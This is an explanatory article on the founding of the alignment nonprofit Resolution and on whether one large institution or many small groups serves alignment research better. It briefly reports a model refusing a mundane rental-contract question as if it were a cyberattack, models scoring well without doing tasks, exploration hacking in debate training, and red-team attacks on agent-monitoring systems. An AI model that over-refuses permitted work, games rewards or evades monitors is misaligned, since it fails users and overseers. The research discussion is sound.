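# Founding a large nonprofit for AI alignment research: one big institution or many small groups

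## Alignment research groups and the founding of Resolution

Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations nobody tested. AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent nonprofits all do alignment research, and most of the nonprofits are small. In June 2026, researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and from Timaeus, one of the small nonprofits, founded a nonprofit that they intended to be large from the start. They launched it as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. They published their reasons, which outsiders can use to examine whether alignment research gains more from one big institution or from many small groups.

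### What alignment researchers do

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. The model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers then check the result in whatever cases they think of, and problems arise in the cases they didn't check. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Around 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that the team had trained mostly to answer factual questions. It was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. After the team trained it on some poetry, it still behaved well on factual questions, but its poems about racism were horrible.

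Generalisation is the way behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. When a chatbot generalises badly, its developers can collect more data and train it again. Alignment researchers worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, because a scoring procedure only works while somebody can tell good answers from bad ones. Irving compares a human scoring work beyond human understanding to a weak opponent in the board game Go. A program trained only to beat that opponent learns moves that exploit the opponent's mistakes, and it then loses badly to a strong player.

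Researchers have long disagreed about how worried to be about this. Irving recalled sketching the question on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019 with Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Amodei thought that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew more capable. Irving expects a break in this pattern somewhere around human level, beyond which there is no data yet. The interviewer, Tom Reed, raised the objection that more capable models should also generalise better. Irving agreed that they may, but thought it unwise to count on this as much as developers do, and mentioned that Anthropic's Claude Fable had refused to answer a mundane question about a rental contract, as if it were part of a cyberattack. Irving later added that models on the market still find ways to score well without doing the task, although their developers have tried hard to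 stop it. Irving also thinks that mistakes in alignment are harder to recover from than mistakes in capability, because developers notice and fix a weak model, while a very capable model with the wrong aims might leave nobody able to fix anything.

Alignment research divides roughly into theory and empirical work, in which researchers train and test models. The company labs (research teams inside the firms that build the most capable models) do empirical work on the strongest models they have. Irving describes their approach as a mix of character training, which tries to give a model generally good dispositions; scalable oversight, in which AI models help people supervise other AI models; and close monitoring to catch whatever goes wrong. Researchers without access to the strongest models can still run small experiments that reproduce a difficulty expected to appear later at full scale.

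Theoretical researchers write down a simplified mathematical model of a training method and try to prove that the method works or that it fails. One goal is an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level once some quantity, such as training time or the amount of data, becomes large enough. According to the launch post by Resolution's founders, such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, which all the leading AI models use. The founders do not expect to prove one for neural networks. They plan to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. Theorists also try to explain how a network turns training data into behaviour. If they understood this well enough, they could rule out some bad outcomes in advance.

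Work on debate shows how experiments and theory inform each other. In debate, a form of scalable oversight, two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope the honest side will win because it can point out the other side's lies. Irving described to 80,000 Hours how Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, tested this with human debaters, who argued over the answers to physics problems before a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes found and fixed one flaw in the rules after another, until she reached one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could present a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find. The honest debater could only say that something was probably wrong, and the judge had no reason to listen. Once the experiments had revealed this problem, it was easy to model mathematically.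 There is no good solution yet, and Irving argues that the problem threatens every method in which models help to supervise models.

One weakness of theory is that its proofs concern simplified versions of real systems. The founders concede this and say that an experiment could add to their confidence even after a formal proof. The history of machine learning also counts against theory, since the field has for decades rewarded people who ran experiments. Irving admits that the company labs could be right to rely on experiments. But he argues that nobody knows which approach will keep working once AI surpasses human level, so somebody should pursue theory seriously, and the labs hardly do any.

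### Who does the research

The company labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have the strongest models and by far the most money, but not many people working on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred. That is a columnist's rough estimate and covers safety broadly, so the number working on alignment itself is presumably lower.

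Among governments, Britain has gone furthest. Its AI Security Institute grew from dozens to hundreds of staff over two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement that it had appointed one of the institute's strategists as chief executive. Only some of the staff work on alignment. Others test models for dangerous capabilities, look for weaknesses in companies' safeguards or advise ministers. The institute also funds alignment research around the world. *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million for this work, which later reached £30 million. University groups usually consist of a professor and a handful of students and postdocs, working at academic speed and with academic computing budgets.

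Staff numbers for the nonprofits are patchy, and some are a year old:

- ARC, the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, California, lists five full-time researchers and one person in operations.
- Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn, had about eight people in 2025.
- Redwood Research, also in Berkeley, had about ten in the same year.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had about nineteen.
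- METR had about thirty in 2025 and has been hiring since. The job site Simplify now places it between 51 and 200, a band too wide to show much except that METR has outgrown the others.

METR is the obvious exception to the rule that these nonprofits are small. It studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. This work is mostly measurement, which helps people see how large the problem is but does not by itself supply a method for aligning a model.

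About seventy organisations, counting company teams and professors' groups, did technical work on AI safety in 2025. They had about 600 full-time staff, an average of about nine each, and only about six organisations had more than twenty. These figures leave out academics who do similar work under another name, so they undercount the field, especially in universities. Below, a small group is an independent organisation of up to about twenty people, usually with one research agenda. A large organisation is an independent one with about forty people or more, working on several agendas.

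### How the nonprofits came to be small

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which opened more than twenty years ago, describes itself as the first organisation to work on the alignment of superintelligence as a technical problem. Much of its research was on agent foundations, the theory of how any mind that pursues goals must reason about itself and its surroundings. MIRI says this effort did not prevent the present emergency, and since summer 2023 it has shifted its focus to communication and AI governance. Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 with a different theoretical programme. ARC's researchers want to train models to report their beliefs honestly. To do this, they have been trying to formalise the kind of rough reasoning that could explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. *My Trip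 to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ARC's reputation as unusually abstract even among safety organisations. ARC also built a team that evaluated the capabilities of AI models, but it tells applicants that this team has since left to become METR.

Redwood Research chose experimental work. In October 2021 it had ten staff, and its leaders wrote that they wanted it to grow into a lab that does lots of alignment work. Four years later it was still about the same size, and it now lists analysis and strategic advice alongside its technical research. Timaeus started in 2023 to work on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study what a neural network learns and when during training. All these groups began with one idea, or with a few people who held strong views about what would work, and people with a different idea tended to start another group. The field as a whole also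 grew by adding groups, while the average group got no bigger. Between 2010 and 2025 the number of technical safety organisations grew by about 24% a year and their combined staff by about 21%.

### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving had worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and early on helped develop the now standard technique of training models on human feedback. In December 2023 Irving left DeepMind for AISI, first as a research director and later as chief scientist. The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, the fund described above. Irving announced a departure from AISI in a May 2026 post, *Reflections on AISI*, explaining that the family was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, where Irving would start a new nonprofit for alignment research.

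When Irving left DeepMind, he thought that most of the technical safety research worth doing fitted better inside an AI company. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes, "This was a bad take!" Some work does go most smoothly inside a company, such as research that needs full access to the inner workings of the strongest models. But Irving argues that people who do that work every day come to think of it as all the work that matters.

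The new organisation went public in June under the name Sequent. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts joined the founding team from AISI. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden, Marco Cozzi and Daniel Murfet came from Timaeus. Murfet is a mathematician who had given up a tenured post to work on singular learning theory. More researchers from both teams joined them. The two teams had already worked together, and Resolution's founders cite that experience as one of the main reasons for joining forces.

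They planned a large office in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Their first fundraising goal was $100 million to $150 million. Jack Clark reported the plan and welcomed it in *Import AI 461*, a newsletter on AI research. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a company lab of the kind the founders had decided not to join. He particularly valued their independence, which would let them raise the alarm if the leading labs did something dangerous.

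The nonprofit kept its original name for two weeks. After the launch, the founders discovered that a friend and former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month earlier to work on formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should). They gave up the name after talking to the company. The founders explained that the new name, Resolution, has two mathematical meanings. Resolution is a classic method for generating proofs in logic, and in geometry the resolution of singularities turns a shape with sharp or crossing points into a smooth one that is easier to analyse.

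The research programme is a portfolio, which here means a set of research bets pursued at the same time. A research bet is a line of work that would help greatly if it worked but may well fail. At launch the founders named five areas that interested them:

- scalable oversight
- learning theory, including singular learning theory
- heuristic arguments, the subject of ARC's research
- game theory
- personas, the study of character-like patterns in a model's behaviour

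They said the final selection would depend on which research directors joined, and the selection has changed since. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving also listed complexity theory, agent foundations and philosophy among the initial areas.

The agent foundations team connects Resolution to the oldest part of the field. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* introduced five researchers, including Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who intend to continue in the spirit of MIRI's former team. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon and interns later. The team joined partly to see whether AI could speed up its research, and it does not want its joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else at Resolution. Gillen personally thinks that work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety work. By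 September, Resolution was also hiring for a philosophy programme. *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* invited applications to study questions such as what honesty means in a model and which research people can safely hand over to one.

Resolution may be growing much faster than its two-year plan, helped by a $160 million grant it has announced from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In summer 2026 a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* described it as "scaling to 60+ staff in six months". An AI model wrote that summary, so the number is best taken as a rough sign of pace. With sixty people, Resolution would be in the middle of its target range and several times the size of ARC, Redwood or Timaeus as it was in 2025.

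### The founders' reasons

Three terms come up in the founders' case. Research automation is the use of AI models to do parts of research, such as proofs, code and experiments. A restricted model is a highly capable AI model that its developer does not offer to the general public. A fixed cost is one that stays about the same however many teams share it. With those in hand, the reasons in Resolution's launch post come down to these:

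1. Research areas can fill gaps in one another, and researchers find those connections faster when they work in the same building and talk regularly. Separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months would get very few rounds in before superintelligence arrives.
2. Developers may refuse to share restricted models with outsiders who lack strong security. Security is largely a fixed cost, and a large organisation can spread it over many research bets.
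3. Research automation takes a great deal of computing and therefore money, which the founders expect to raise more easily as one organisation than as several small ones.
4. Automation also takes engineering on a scale that small nonprofits find hard to reach. A team that runs into an obstacle can warn the others, who may not have noticed it.
5. No single research bet is likely to succeed, so it makes sense to run many in parallel and hope that a few come off.
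6. No large organisation in alignment concentrates on theory. One with well-known scientists at its head could attract excellent theorists from other fields.
7. Outside the company labs, the founders can speak loudly if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, and they can more easily resist the pull towards the work the labs already do.

### A narrower newcomer

Another new nonprofit centred on theory, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), followed Resolution in August 2026, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs (a way to prove a statement without revealing anything else); the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute.

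RESI takes cryptography as its model. People improvised early codes and patched them each time they were broken. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and then built schemes that met the definition under stated assumptions. RESI's founders hope to do the same for superintelligence by defining safety precisely, designing mechanisms whose guarantees can be analysed before deployment, and proving that some goals are impossible. They largely leave interpretability, alignment training and the testing of existing models to others. Resolution's programme covers several of those subjects, along with learning theory and philosophy. Both organisations plan to use AI heavily in their research. RESI plans to have working groups and a stream of visitors, which is closer to an academic institute than to a company lab, and it has not published a staffing target.

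### The four options

A donor with money to give, or a researcher choosing where to work, has four main ways to add to alignment research:

| Option | What it involves | Present example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new large organisation | Founders bring several research agendas together under one management, with common funding, security and tools | Resolution |
| Many small groups | Separate organisations each pursue their own agenda and raise their own money | Most existing alignment nonprofits |
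| Enlarging existing groups | Donors pay for more staff and computing at organisations that already have leaders and an agenda | FAR.AI, ARC |
| Joining a company lab | Researchers work on alignment as employees of a firm that builds the most capable models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |

The two options overlap in places. Resolution has a federated structure, in which divisions choose their own research, culture and hires, to keep some of the virtues of small groups inside a large one. Its founders also expect other organisations to expand and new ones to appear, and they say they will advocate for small groups with donors. Nobody is proposing to merge the whole field into one institution, so the useful comparison is where the next researcher or the next million dollars would do the most good.

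Existing groups are already expanding, though this gets less attention than the founding of new ones. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, told applicants for its People Operations Generalist post that it expected to roughly double in size over eighteen months. Resolution's founders say that ARC and Simplex, both small theory groups, are scaling up. Unlike a new organisation, an existing group has a record that donors can inspect, and it does not need to find new leaders. But more staff do not necessarily bring more research agendas, since a group can grow from ten people to forty while pursuing the same idea. Groups that want to grow also do not always manage it, as Redwood found after 2021.

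Resolution's founders acknowledge that a researcher who joins a company lab gets the strongest models, existing security and a view of how the company trains its systems. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving argued against joining because the labs already employ many safety researchers, so one more adds less there than in a government institute or a nonprofit. He added that colleagues would probably pick up some of a departing researcher's work. The argument applies to people moving one at a time, and Irving said the result would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the labs together.

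## Exchange of ideas between research areas

The founders' first reason for building one organisation is that partial results from one line of research may supply what another lacks. Resolution's launch post gives several examples, two of which are specific enough to examine.

### When to intervene and what to reward

Training changes a model through many small adjustments, some of which probably matter much more than others. Irving pictures training as a path with forks, where a small push may decide which lasting pattern of behaviour the model settles into. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that researchers could map these forks in a small model. They would save perhaps a thousand copies of it during training, nudge it at the points where it could go either way, and trace where the paths separate and rejoin. If developers had a test for an approaching fork, they could put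 more effort into that part of training.

Learning theory is the natural place to look for such a test, and Timaeus's singular learning theory is one candidate, but it would not be enough. The founders say the theory might provide ways to adjust a model without showing which adjustments to make. For example, researchers might discover that a model learns its habits about admitting mistakes in the third week of training and still be unable to judge which of its answers to reward.

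Scalable oversight has the opposite gap. A debate between two models may help a judge recognise a good answer, but careful debates are too expensive to hold for every answer in a training run. Suppose developers can afford 10,000 debates and training has 100 stages. If they don't know which stages matter most for honesty, they hold 100 debates at each. If learning theorists can show that the model's honesty depends mostly on two stages, the developers can hold 5,000 debates at each of those instead of 100.

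Debate researchers also need to know what kind of knowledge a model is likely to acquire. A model may learn a good rule of thumb from thousands of examples but have no step-by-step argument for it. It would then struggle to defend a true answer in a debate. Learning theorists could help by working out which rules of thumb training tends to produce.

So far, the exchange of ideas between research areas is a plan. The launch post describes what each area could give the other but cites no finished result. When asked which technique he would bet on, Irving named some combination of personas, learning theory and scalable oversight. He added that not everyone at Resolution should share his view of how they fit together.

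### A safe equilibrium that training may not reach

In game theory, players are at an equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only their own strategy. Driving on the left is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone will crash, and so is driving on the right. The inventors of a debate method try to write rules under which both debaters are honest at equilibrium, because a debater who lied would score worse. Even if they prove this, training starts from some other point and changes the models gradually, so it may settle into a different equilibrium or never settle. The founders consider a debate method useless if practical training cannot reach its safe equilibria.

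Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treated this as a problem in its own right. They outlined the argument a developer could make for the safety of an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The developer would have to show four things:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain by switching to any other strategy.
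2. At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small once the system is in use, because training continues.
4. A few wrong answers cannot cause a disaster in the setting where the system works.

Theorists who prove that a debate method rewards honesty are working on the second point. There is little evidence for the first. Computers can quickly find equilibria in some games small enough to write out as a table, but debate in ordinary language is not one of them. Training can also get stuck, and Buhl and colleagues thought learning theorists might be able to work out when. They worried most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some high-scoring strategy, so training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might never use certain good counterarguments. They did not know how to rule this out, and called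 it a major gap.

They did list six ideas about where to look, including one that drew on singular learning theory and another on heuristic explanations, which are close to ARC's subject. All four authors worked at AISI, and they published about a year before the merger with Timaeus, so researchers at one organisation had already spotted a possible use for work done at two others. But they had only one line in a list of suggestions, and turning it into a working method would probably take months of joint effort.

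An experiment has since shown that the problem can arise in practice, at least with small models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two models on a debate method whose inventors had designed it to defeat the long, muddled arguments Barnes had found in human debates. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks the smaller claim on which the estimator seems most mistaken, and the debate continues from there until it reaches a claim simple enough for a stronger model to check. The questions came from a reading test with known answers. Both debaters began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which is tiny by current standards.

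The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from its starting point. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. If training had worked as the theory assumes, the estimator's probabilities would have become more accurate and the prover would have learned to exploit the remaining errors. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way training works, and argue that the models' small size doesn't fully explain the failure. Their results don't rule out that the models were simply too weak to play the game, since the provers often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one, and the checking was noisy. Still, nobody could have predicted the failure from proofs about equilibrium alone, which supports the founders' view that people who study debate need people who study training.

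### How often researchers need to talk

The founders base their timing argument on how often researchers can exchange ideas before superintelligence arrives. If it is three years away, separate organisations that share ideas every six months get six exchanges, while researchers who talk every week get about 156. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that AI developers have tighter feedback loops than universities and small nonprofits, and that Resolution wants to make alignment research equally fast.

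Groups that meet weekly instead of every six months have 26 times as many conversations, but they will not make 26 times as much progress, because people need something new to talk about. Suppose it takes two months to turn a colleague's idea into a result worth passing back. Groups that meet every six months complete six such steps in three years, since each result waits four months for the next meeting. Groups that meet monthly complete eighteen, and groups that meet weekly complete about the same number, because each step still takes two months of research. Most of the gain comes from meeting monthly instead of twice a year, and separate organisations can manage a monthly call.

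Research automation could make frequent contact much more useful, provided that people could absorb results quickly enough. If AI models cut the work between exchanges from two months to one week, monthly meetings would allow 36 steps and weekly meetings 156. The founders' case for working side by side therefore depends partly on their case for automation. Automation also helped attract the agent foundations team, and Gillen named no particular match with another division.

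The arithmetic also depends on the deadline and on the six-month figure. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive within two to three years, but he said in the interview that it could take ten, and meeting every six months for ten years would allow twenty exchanges. The founders offer no evidence that separate groups share ideas only every six months, and AISI and Timaeus were separate organisations when they began to work together.

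### An illustration with two areas

More contact helps only if there are matches to find. A small model, using only assumed numbers, shows how much this could matter.

Suppose two research areas succeed or fail independently, each with a 5% chance of full success and a 30% chance of only partial success. Two partial successes fit together half the time, but this helps only if somebody notices and follows it up, which happens 80% of the time within one organisation and 20% of the time across two.

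The chance that at least one area fully succeeds is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, whether the researchers work in one organisation or two. The chance that both succeed only partially is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, and in half of those cases, or 4.5%, the results fit together. One organisation notices 80% of these matches, which adds 3.6 percentage points, for a total of about 13.4%. Two organisations notice 20%, which adds 0.9 points, for a total of about 10.7%, so the single organisation is about a quarter more likely to succeed.

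| Assumptions | One organisation | Two organisations | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 13.4% | 10.7% | 2.7 |
| Results fit a quarter of the time | 11.6% | 10.2% | 1.4 |
| Two organisations notice 60% of fits | 13.4% | 12.5% | 0.9 |
| Chance of partial success is 10% | 10.2% | 9.9% | 0.3 |

If two organisations noticed as many fits as one, the advantage of a single organisation would disappear, whatever the other numbers were. The chance of full success makes no difference to the advantage. Both areas need partial success, though, so cutting the chance of it to a third cuts the advantage to a ninth. This counts against research with a long horizon. Gillen expects agent foundations work to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, so over three years that team may have few partial results to combine with anyone else's.

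The argument gets stronger as areas are added, since the five areas the founders named at launch form ten pairs. If every pair behaved like the first, the chance of success would be about 44% in one organisation, compared with 30% across five separate ones. These figures assume that any two areas fit together half the time, which is generous. If the chance of a fit is one in ten, they fall to 28% and 24%.

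### Neighbouring labs in Paris

Nobody has measured how often alignment researchers notice fits of this kind, so the evidence has to come from other sciences. Ordinary offices provide little evidence, because researchers who already want to work together try to sit near each other. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, avoided this problem by studying the Jussieu campus in Paris. Asbestos removal there, which began in 1997, forced labs to move, often at short notice and with little say in where they went, so many ended up with neighbours they had not chosen.

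Catalini collected about 39,500 publications from 1980 to 2010 and compared pairs of labs before and after they began sharing a building, using other pairs to account for general trends. Over the period, 383 pairs moved into the same building and 248 moved apart. Labs that became neighbours were 3.5 times more likely to publish together. But only 0.4% of lab pairs published together in any given year, so the increase was about one and a half percentage points, and most neighbours still produced no joint paper in a typical year.

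Catalini also found no rise until two or more years after a move. Papers take time to write and publish, so the useful conversations presumably began earlier, but this is still a long wait for people who expect superintelligence within three years. Resolution might do better than Jussieu, because its founders are choosing research areas they expect to interact, while building work determined which of the Paris labs became neighbours.

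Most of the gain came from labs whose papers had shared few keywords and references beforehand. Catalini found no clear effect for labs with similar interests, whose members would meet at conferences anyway. Alignment is a small field, and many of its researchers already know one another's work. But a complexity theorist who studies debate and a geometer who studies learning come from fields with little shared literature, and Resolution hopes to recruit more mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists from outside alignment.

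Neighbouring labs did not publish together significantly less often after they moved apart. Scientists who already knew each other could apparently keep collaborating from a distance, although fewer of their joint papers were in the most cited quarter.

All these labs belonged to one campus, and the average distance between them was only 170 metres. The study is therefore evidence about sharing a building, and provides little evidence about whether researchers should share an employer. The benefit might be just as large for two independent nonprofits on the same corridor, and smaller for a single organisation with staff on three continents.

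### Remote teams

Some of Resolution's researchers work remotely. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared teams in a single city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents. It counted a paper as disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without also citing the older work it built on. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores very high, while a 2001 paper on the human genome scores low. Among teams in one city, 28% of papers were disruptive, compared with 22% among teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart.

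Much of this gap reflects differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size, individual authors and several other factors, the gap shrank to 20.4% against 19.5%. Papers by distant teams also drew more citations on average. Distance seems to do a little harm, but these comparisons are still between teams that chose how to work.

How scientists divided up the work is more relevant to Resolution. About 90,000 of the papers listed who did what. The same scientists helped conceive the research 63% of the time when they worked with people in their own city, but 51% of the time when they worked remotely. Their part in running experiments hardly changed. In remote teams, the least established authors were especially unlikely to develop ideas with the most established ones, and junior staff far from Berkeley might have the same problem.

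Noticing that two partial results fit together is surely closer to conceiving research than to carrying it out. Such an idea is often vague at first and hard to put in an email. Other exchanges work well at a distance. According to the launch post, people working on heuristic arguments have been producing conjectures in complexity theory, which specialists in other areas may be able to settle. A mathematician can work on a precisely stated conjecture from anywhere.

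Time zones add a further difficulty. An earlier version of the study, *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (2022), reported that 24% of papers by remote teams within one time zone were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams that spanned several, before adjusting for differences between teams. Berkeley is eight hours behind London for most of the year, so the two offices share little of the working day.

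A shared employer may make up for some of the distance between researchers. According to *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, a larger technology cluster also raises the productivity of inventors in other clusters when companies have sites in both, however far apart they are. This is evidence, which the Jussieu study could not provide, that the organisation itself has an effect. However, it comes from companies and their patents, which are only loosely related to alignment theory.

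### The cost of communication

The number of possible pairs among n people is n(n−1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the headcount. Eight people, about the size of Timaeus in 2025, form 28 pairs, while forty form 780 and eighty form 3,160. If everyone talked to everyone else for 15 minutes a month, it would take each person less than two hours in a group of eight and about twenty hours in an organisation of eighty.

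No sensible organisation has everyone talk to everyone else. If forty people form five teams of eight and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs who talk falls from 780 to 150 (140 within teams and ten among the leaders). Resolution's divisions, whose directors have a good deal of autonomy, should save time in a similar way. But a useful match may depend on a detail that a junior researcher knows and a director never hears about. It can then go unnoticed as easily as it would between two separate nonprofits, so putting eighty people under one management does not guarantee the 80% in the two-area model.

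Hierarchy can also make people less willing to speak. Irving described a chat channel where junior researchers discuss the details of their work while senior executives look on. The discussion inevitably moves into private messages, where colleagues elsewhere in the organisation can't learn from it.

AI models might take over some of the work of finding connections between research areas, by reading every draft and failed attempt in an organisation and suggesting links that no person has time to look for. Irving acknowledged the wish to give models all of their organisation's context, but said that going too far would be dystopian and that staff should be able to hold meetings that models do not monitor. Models can also read whatever other organisations publish, so they would help separate groups find connections too.

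### Cheaper ways to exchange ideas

Small groups can get some of these benefits without merging. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who put scientists from the same university in a room for 90 minutes to share information about their work. Pairs who had shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. The effect was much smaller than at Jussieu, but it required only a short meeting and no relocation.

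*What's New Under the Sun*, Matt Clancy's newsletter about research on innovation, draws on Catalini's study and others to argue that physical proximity matters a lot for forming new working relationships but much less once people have them. If so, a few weeks of visits followed by regular calls might provide most of the benefits of a permanent shared office. The researchers from AISI and Timaeus, who already knew one another, would also have had less to gain from sharing an office than the newcomers they are now hiring. Groups that want more chance meetings could rent space in the same building and keep their own managers and funding.

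Open publication is an easy way to share ideas between research areas. Resolution intends to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether results could be misused, so other groups can build on much of its work. But papers tend to leave out half-formed ideas and failed attempts, which may be what a researcher in another area most needs to hear about.

A merged organisation can also follow up a match more easily once somebody has spotted it. Suppose the follow-up would take a researcher three months. A small group with one agenda would have to put its own work aside, and perhaps ask its funder first. A large organisation with money in hand can give a willing researcher the three months, if the division's director agrees.

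## Sharing the cost of security, model access and automation

Teams that work together can also share fixed costs, such as the salary of a security officer who can look after the laptops of ten researchers or of thirty. If F is the fixed cost, n is the number of teams sharing it and v is what each team spends on its own account, then each team pays:

F/n + v

As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose it costs $4 million a year to meet a developer's security demands. A team on its own pays the whole $4 million, while eight teams that share the cost pay $0.5 million each. If every team also spends $0.2 million on its own equipment and training, the totals are:

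| Teams sharing | Share of the fixed cost | Own cost | Total per team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $4 million | $0.2 million | $4.2 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $0.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 4 | $1 million | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 8 | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.7 million |
| 16 | $0.25 million | $0.2 million | $0.45 million |

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Each team saves $3 million when the pool grows from one team to four, but only $0.25 million when it grows from eight to sixteen. Four teams of eight come to 32 people. Cost sharing is therefore a good reason to be bigger than ARC or Timaeus, but a weak reason to grow from 40 people to 80.

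In practice F rises as teams join, because there are more accounts to protect and more staff to vet. If each extra team added $0.3 million, eight teams would pay $6.1 million in total, or about $0.76 million each, still far below $4 million. The number of teams that need the service matters more. If only two of the eight work with restricted models, the organisation is paying $2 million for each team that benefits, and the other six have to follow the security rules without benefiting from them.

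The formula applies no matter who employs the teams. If eight independent nonprofits could agree to split one security bill, they would pay the same as eight divisions of Resolution.

### Restricted models and the security they call for

A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help criminals as well as the software's maintainers, so its developer may want to build safeguards before releasing it to the public. Developers also worry that competitors could train their own models on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for keeping some safety information private: malicious actors could use part of it, and part of it, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

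Outside researchers normally use a model over the internet without holding a copy, so it can't be stolen from them. But a thief who took over a researcher's account could use the model, and leaked answers might contain dangerous information. A developer might therefore ask outsiders to vet their staff, work only on managed laptops, log in with physical keys, keep the model's output on a separate network and record every query. Somebody also has to monitor those records and respond at any hour if something looks wrong.

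A small group may be unable to pay for this. With a budget of $2 million a year, it cannot spend $4 million on security, however useful the model would be. An organisation with $50 million could do so with 8% of its budget. This is the best version of the founders' argument that size helps, because a group that can afford only half the necessary security gets no access. But Resolution also concedes that a developer may not be the only one deciding who gets a model. If a government has a say, for example, good security may not be enough.

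Tight security also makes it harder to help other groups. The founders hope to share their automation tools with sibling organisations but say it is unclear how to reconcile this with the security needed for the strongest models. They could apply the strict rules to one division and leave the others more open. That would protect the exchange with outsiders, but fewer teams would share the cost of security, and the rules would put a barrier between divisions that joined the organisation to talk to one another.

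### Who got access in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The company hosted six METR staff in its offices and supplied their equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings but cannot veto what METR publishes.

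OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI systems) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

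Size explains little of this. METR is large for a nonprofit, but Apollo had only about nineteen people in 2025. Anthropic also gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators, including Accenture, a consulting firm with hundreds of thousands of employees. The six METR staff who work with Anthropic use its offices and equipment, so Anthropic bears much of the security cost. In the formula's terms, Anthropic pays F and METR pays only v. Size may still help indirectly, because METR can spare six people for one company and ARC, with five researchers, could not.

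Trust seems to have mattered more. METR had published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in October 2025 and another in March 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal security and agent-monitoring systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR had also published its approach to protecting confidential information. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The desks in Anthropic's offices came after a year of smaller arrangements that had gone well. Funding alone can't give a new organisation such a record, although Irving and his colleagues bring some standing with developers from their time at AISI.

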